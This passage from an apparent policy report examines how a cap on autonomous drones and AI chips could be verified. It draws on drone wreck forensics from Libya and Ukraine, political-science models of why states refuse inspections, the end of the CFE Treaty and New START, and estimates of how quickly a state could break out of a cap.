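The missing-chip test has exceptions, because a drone can home in on a radar signal without an AI chip. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reports that Russia has begun fitting some Geran-2 attack drones with passive radar seekers, which detect air-defence radars for the drones to attack. Whether such a drone is autonomous depends on the treaty's definition, and Gubrud and Altmann would exempt simple homing weapons such as heat-seeking missiles.

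Flight logs, images and video from a drone's memory may show what it did before it crashed. Battlefield sensors could also reveal reactions faster than any operator's, but an autonomous drone that searched slowly could not be identified this way. Hundreds of drones attacking together probably do not each have a pilot. They may only be following preset routes, so Kallenborn would look for signs that they changed their behaviour in response to events.

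He does not expect forensics to settle every case. Investigators often have no reference copy of a military drone's software to compare with what they find, and its makers may have encrypted the data or fitted a self-destruct device.

### The dispute over the Kargu-2

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack rests on much weaker evidence. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes.

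The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. But it did not identify a particular autonomous attack, and because it listed the weapons with an "or", it is unclear which ones hit the retreating troops. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. A National Public Radio story on WRVO (2021) pointed out that the panel did not explicitly report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

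For this part of its report, the panel cited confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media. It mentioned no radio intercepts or flight logs, though the confidential sources may have had some. Theatrum Belli's French commentary *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* questioned whether anyone could establish full autonomy without intercepting the drones' radio traffic.

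Turkey did not give the panel detailed answers about its arms supplies to Libya. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could carry the technology.

UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that it was impossible to say whether the drones counted as autonomous weapons. They could probably recognise moving objects, but their operators had programmed the mission, which is a form of human control. Even examining the drones' internal parts might not have settled the question. The manufacturer's advertising was also poor evidence, since companies tend to exaggerate what their AI can do.

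Glass boxes would probably not have helped in Libya. The Kargu-2s arrived in breach of a UN arms embargo, so their supplier is unlikely to have registered them with an international body.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have far more wreckage to study, but it does not always show whether a person chose the target. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U drone can select its own targets. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reported that it carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, operators could use the mobile network to fly it manually. The hardware therefore cannot show who chose the target in a particular attack. The drone also navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it would need computing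 power even if a person chose every target.

The evidence is stronger for a version of the Molniya, another Russian attack drone. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that it was flying in a group of about six drones, none transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same computer as the V2U.

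The data on the drone's computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images and the code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out propane tanks by itself. It failed to fly around a nearby building and exploded short of its target.

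The missing antennas, the radio silence and the code all point to autonomy, so this case is much better documented than the one in Libya. But nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the accused state. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but that does not show what software they ran. The reporters saw the wrecks of two other drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three people. Some of the findings predate the deaths, as Zakharchenko (2026) reported on autonomous Molniyas three days earlier in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*.

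Diplomats could still disagree about whether this drone was an autonomous weapon. The chair of the Geneva expert group based the distinction on whether personnel choose a particular target or only a category. Here, operators seem to have chosen the petrol station while the software chose a tank.

Investigators may also learn less from future wrecks. The easiest drones to examine are those that failed to explode, and Russia can respond to the published findings by encrypting its software.

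### What use records could add to a production cap

A state that built 300,000 autonomous drones over its limit and kept them in storage would leave no attack records and no wrecks. That evidence would appear only once the state used the drones, too late to prevent a breakout. A state could also exceed its cap and still have a person approve every attack.

Records of use could still help fill in the stock equation, because small drones leave the stock mainly when armies use or lose them. If a state began the year with 100,000 drones, used or lost 450,000 and ended with 250,000, it must have acquired 600,000. If it had declared an output of 500,000 and imported none, it would have to explain the other 100,000. The result can be no more accurate than the figure for losses, which is the hardest for inspectors to check.

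Wrecks can expose false declarations more directly. Inspectors could check a drone's serial number against the register. They could also use the dates on its parts to disprove a claim that it was built before the cap, though they would have to rule out repairs. For example, The Insider reports that the Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile was made in March 2025.

Ukraine already publishes a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries in the database in November. Nine of the component records were for Nvidia parts, from seven types of weapon. The database can show that a type of weapon contains an AI computer, but these totals do not show how many such weapons Russia has built.

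To estimate that number, investigators would need to know what share of a state's drones were autonomous. If 30 of 200 recovered drones had autonomous targeting software, the estimated share would be 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. For an output of one million drones, that would mean between 100,000 and 200,000 autonomous ones. But this range is valid only if investigators are equally likely to recover both kinds. If autonomous drones were twice as likely to survive in a readable state, the true share would be about 8 per cent, or roughly 80,000 drones.

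## Why states accept, refuse or abandon verification

Most ways of checking a production cap need the host government's consent. Governments have often refused it, and some that agreed later withdrew it. Two studies by political scientists attribute many of these refusals to concern about what inspectors might learn beyond whether the state is complying.

### When openness is dangerous

Rivals could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating is only part of the reason. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because the inspectors would also discover their military weaknesses.

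They model a state that may arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. In each round, secret arming costs the state k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone notices if it succeeds. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the rival detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for delay, the rival can offer enough to make the state comply if

> [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the total the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the state can lose if the deal collapses. G is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if its rival caught and punished it. With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, and a 10 per cent chance of success per round, the rival must detect at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the rival must detect at least 63 per cent.

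Inspectors make cheating more likely to be detected, but their access may also help a rival attack or outbuild the inspected state. Above a certain level of access, the rival would gain more by using what it learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is below that level.

Between the world wars, negotiators could limit battleships without inspections because spies could see the ships under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. Its naval leaders feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

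Early in the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The two sides reached a deal after narrowing the inspections. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

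In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had given up its forbidden weapons. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt.

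Coe and Vaynman argue that complete inspection of Iraq was feasible because American-led investigators managed it after 2003 at modest cost. But those investigators worked under a military occupation, so their success is weak evidence of what a sovereign government would have allowed. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the arming was due to the danger of openness.

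### Placing missiles, chemicals, drones and chips

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this conflict worst and rate each one on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions, judging by their appearance, how states develop and deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the versions are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

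They applied the scales to 24 military technologies, some of which changed position over time, giving 29 cases. The table shows three of their placements. They left out microprocessors because these are components rather than weapons, so the row for AI chips extends their method.

| Technology | Can observers distinguish military from civilian versions? | How widely is it used? | Expected prospects for a treaty | Result so far |
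|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Best | SALT, START and New START |
| Chemicals | No | Narrowly by armed forces, widely by industry | Modest, with intrusive inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Drones since 2006 | No | Widely by both | Worst | No treaty |
| AI chips | No | Widely by industry, increasingly by armed forces | Worst, or close to it | No treaty |

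Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone". Of the five cases they put in it, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has no inspections. Their best evidence comes from failed American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that the disclosures required for inspections might create an unacceptable risk. But officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also call it unverifiable, so such statements don't prove that verification was the real obstacle.

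Chips may fit the dead zone less well than the table suggests. A production cap would count every AI chip, so inspectors would not need to know whether a buyer was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have limited all motor vehicles instead of distinguishing army trucks from civilian ones. They add that this would have been costly for the civilian economy, and a chip cap has the same drawback.

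Inspectors counting new chips also wouldn't have to visit every site that uses AI. At a packaging plant, they would learn trade secrets but little about a country's air defences. Counting new chips is therefore more like inspecting chemical plants, which industry accepted after pressing for limits on inspections. Data centres that do military work are a harder case. The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors extensive access to Iran's civilian nuclear plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, provided no monitoring of the military bases where Iran reportedly tested explosives. If a chip treaty had a similar exemption, a state could hide chips at its military sites.

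Small drones fit the dead zone much better. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a rival inspecting even a civilian drone factory would learn where military drones could be made in wartime, and which buildings to bomb. Large combat drones look more like other military aircraft, which are easier to tell from civilian ones.

The two studies disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point to a change in the missiles, which armies had moved into silos while space rockets still used large open launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, rules on visible differences, like those in SALT II, would make cheating easier to see.

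For AI in general, they expect "insurmountable challenges" and suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

### How two treaties ended

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) broke down over where Russia could keep its troops. In 1999, the parties signed an updated version that replaced the limits on the two blocs with limits on each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia rejected this condition and objected to NATO's expansion. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing data and allowing inspections on its territory.

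After Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2007, NATO members kept applying it to Russia until November 2011. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and NATO members then suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended for political reasons. Other governments already knew that Russia had troops in Georgia and Moldova, and more inspections would not have settled whether it had to remove them. No new treaty limits conventional forces across Europe.

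New START lost its verification in stages. After the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, the United States and Russia still exchanged about 5,600 notifications over the next three years. In August 2022, the United States tried to resume inspections and Russia refused. Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* gives Russia's stated reason as unequal access to American sites. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* attributes the refusal to American support for Ukraine.

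When Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he complained that NATO specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and that the West now wanted to inspect such sites. His complaint is close to Coe and Vaynman's argument. Russia had accepted the same inspections for years, but the war made access to its bases look more dangerous.

The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, American officials never detected a Russian breakout, but in three consecutive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they judged any excess during 2022 not to have been militarily significant, and military significance was Nitze's test.

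The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. It therefore expired on schedule on 5 February 2026, after diplomacy failed to produce a replacement. DW reported that hours later Donald Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and asked for a new one. American officials also objected that it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or include China.

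Since then, restraint has been only informal. Liang reports that Russia promised in February to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russian officials confirmed talks about a six-month understanding, but American officials did not confirm them. Such promises do not require either side to supply data or admit inspectors.

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, adds that the statement gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

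Trump told Fox News that day that China would stop its nuclear build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. NTI puts China's stockpile in the low 600s. The side with the smaller stock of chips would raise the same objection to a cap on chip production.

### How fast a state could break out

A state that stopped making AI chips would need months to resume deliveries, because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in a fab, and testing and packaging take about two more. The table assumes that the state has enough memory chips, that its plants can make 200,000 H100-equivalents a month, and that an extra million would be militarily significant. For drones, it uses the production rate Zelensky claimed for Ukraine, 10 million a year, and treats 50,000 as a significant number, as in the earlier example. The restart times for the closed fab and the drone workshops are guesses.

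| Starting point | First finished units | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip dies already made and stored, with the fab restarting at once | 2 months | 7 months |
| A fab that is still making phone processors | 5 months | 10 months |
| A fab that has closed and needs six months to restart | 11 months | 16 months |
| Drone workshops that need two weeks to recall workers and collect parts | 2 weeks | 16 days |

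Suppose that inspectors notice the restart of the working fab after one month, and that the other government takes two months to decide on a response. If it has an equal fab in the same condition, it will always be three months behind. The lead is then

> lead = monthly output × (months to detect + months to decide) + hidden stock

With no hidden stock, the cheater's lead is 200,000 × 3 = 600,000 chips, which is below the one million that would be significant. If the cheater has also hidden dies for 600,000 chips, the lead doubles to 1.2 million, which is another reason to count unfinished chips. Stored warheads created a similar worry after New START. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could.

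Real chip industries differ greatly in output. At their estimated 2026 rates, Nvidia's suppliers would make about 5.8 million H100-equivalents in a three-month head start, while Huawei's would make 220,000. China could not match an American breakout simply by restarting its own plants. But much of Nvidia's output comes from Taiwan, so the American government could not order that breakout alone.

Drone production leaves almost no time for detection. Workshops making 10 million drones a year produce 50,000 in less than two days. If the other side took two weeks to notice and two more to decide, the violator would lead by about 770,000 drones, even if the other side's workshops could restart equally fast. A state could protect itself better by keeping strong air defences or a permitted stock of its own drones than by relying on quick detection.

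Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a deal can still be possible when one state would be slow to respond to a violation. Without a deal, its rival could arm anyway, and the slower state would take just as long to react. If monitoring were perfect and revealed no secrets, a deal would leave that state no weaker and save both sides money. This reasoning fails if the slower state closes factories or dismisses engineers because it trusts the treaty. If its rival then broke the treaty, the slower state would be weaker than if it had never signed.

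### Who would judge, and what would follow

In the model, any costly response to cheating has the same purpose, whether it is an invasion, limited strikes, a covert attempt to overthrow the government, sanctions or a matching build-up. Real governments would treat these very differently. Few would risk war over 900 missing chips, and a threat will not deter cheating if nobody believes it.

The INF Treaty shows how slowly states can respond after a violation is detected. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing the banned 9M729 missile. Russia denied it, and no court or neutral body could settle the dispute. The United States put two Russian companies on a trade blacklist in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. By then Russia had deployed the missile, and the American withdrawal released Russia from its obligations as well.

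Some critics of arms control think governments hesitate to accuse others of cheating because they want to preserve agreements. Accusers also risk exposing their sources, as do states that request challenge inspections. Public proof of one violation can also tempt other parties to cheat.

Under New START, each government judged the other's compliance for itself. A joint commission discussed problems but could not rule on them. It last met in October 2021. Daley outlines a different arrangement for an American-Chinese agreement on large AI training runs. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

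Such an agreement could shorten the two months spent deciding in the chip example, but each government would still have to carry out the penalty. A secretariat could also protect the host by reporting only whether it had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the monitor is honest and that neither side has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

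For chips, parties could start with penalties short of ending the treaty. They could respond to an unexplained mismatch with a recount, to a refused inspection with a halt to sales of chipmaking machines, and to a confirmed hidden production line with extra production of their own. Supplying these machines gives exporters leverage that they lack over drone workshops. They have less of this leverage over China, because export controls already keep it from buying the most advanced machines. The United States might have to relax some controls as part of a deal before it could threaten to restore them.

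### Whether to start before a deal is possible

Panda and McKeon want technical experts to prepare now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. Their essay includes an image of American and Soviet flags flying together at the Nevada Test Site during the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. The Americans favoured burying a cable beside the bomb, because the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable showed the explosion's size. The Soviet side preferred seismometers. In a 1988 experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. In 1990, the two governments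 agreed on detailed rules that used both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December.

The experiment only partly supports starting work on verification before politics allows a deal. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to it in December 1987, at the summit where they signed the INF Treaty, so relations had already improved. A better example is from 1986, when a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers near the Soviet test site, even though the American government opposed a complete test ban.

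Sceptics doubt that the leading state would ever accept limits in such a fast-moving contest. Daley points out that a large enough lead in AI might be permanent. A government that expected such a lead would have no reason to accept a cap or even monitoring, though its rival might welcome both. Vaynman and Volpe see a similar problem with states that are behind, since China seems unwilling to discuss nuclear limits until it catches up. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings about large training runs is more plausible, because both sides could continue development. He adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

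These objections count heavily against signing a cap now but much less against a joint experiment, which would not limit anyone's output. The two sides could each hide a few racks of older chips in an ordinary data centre and see whether the other's inspectors found them. The inspectors could still learn other things, so each side might choose a building with no military customers.

Political openings can also come with little warning. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible. If states wait for an opening in 2028 to start preparing, and preparation takes the five years that Harack and colleagues estimated for data-centre rules, inspectors might not be ready until 2033.
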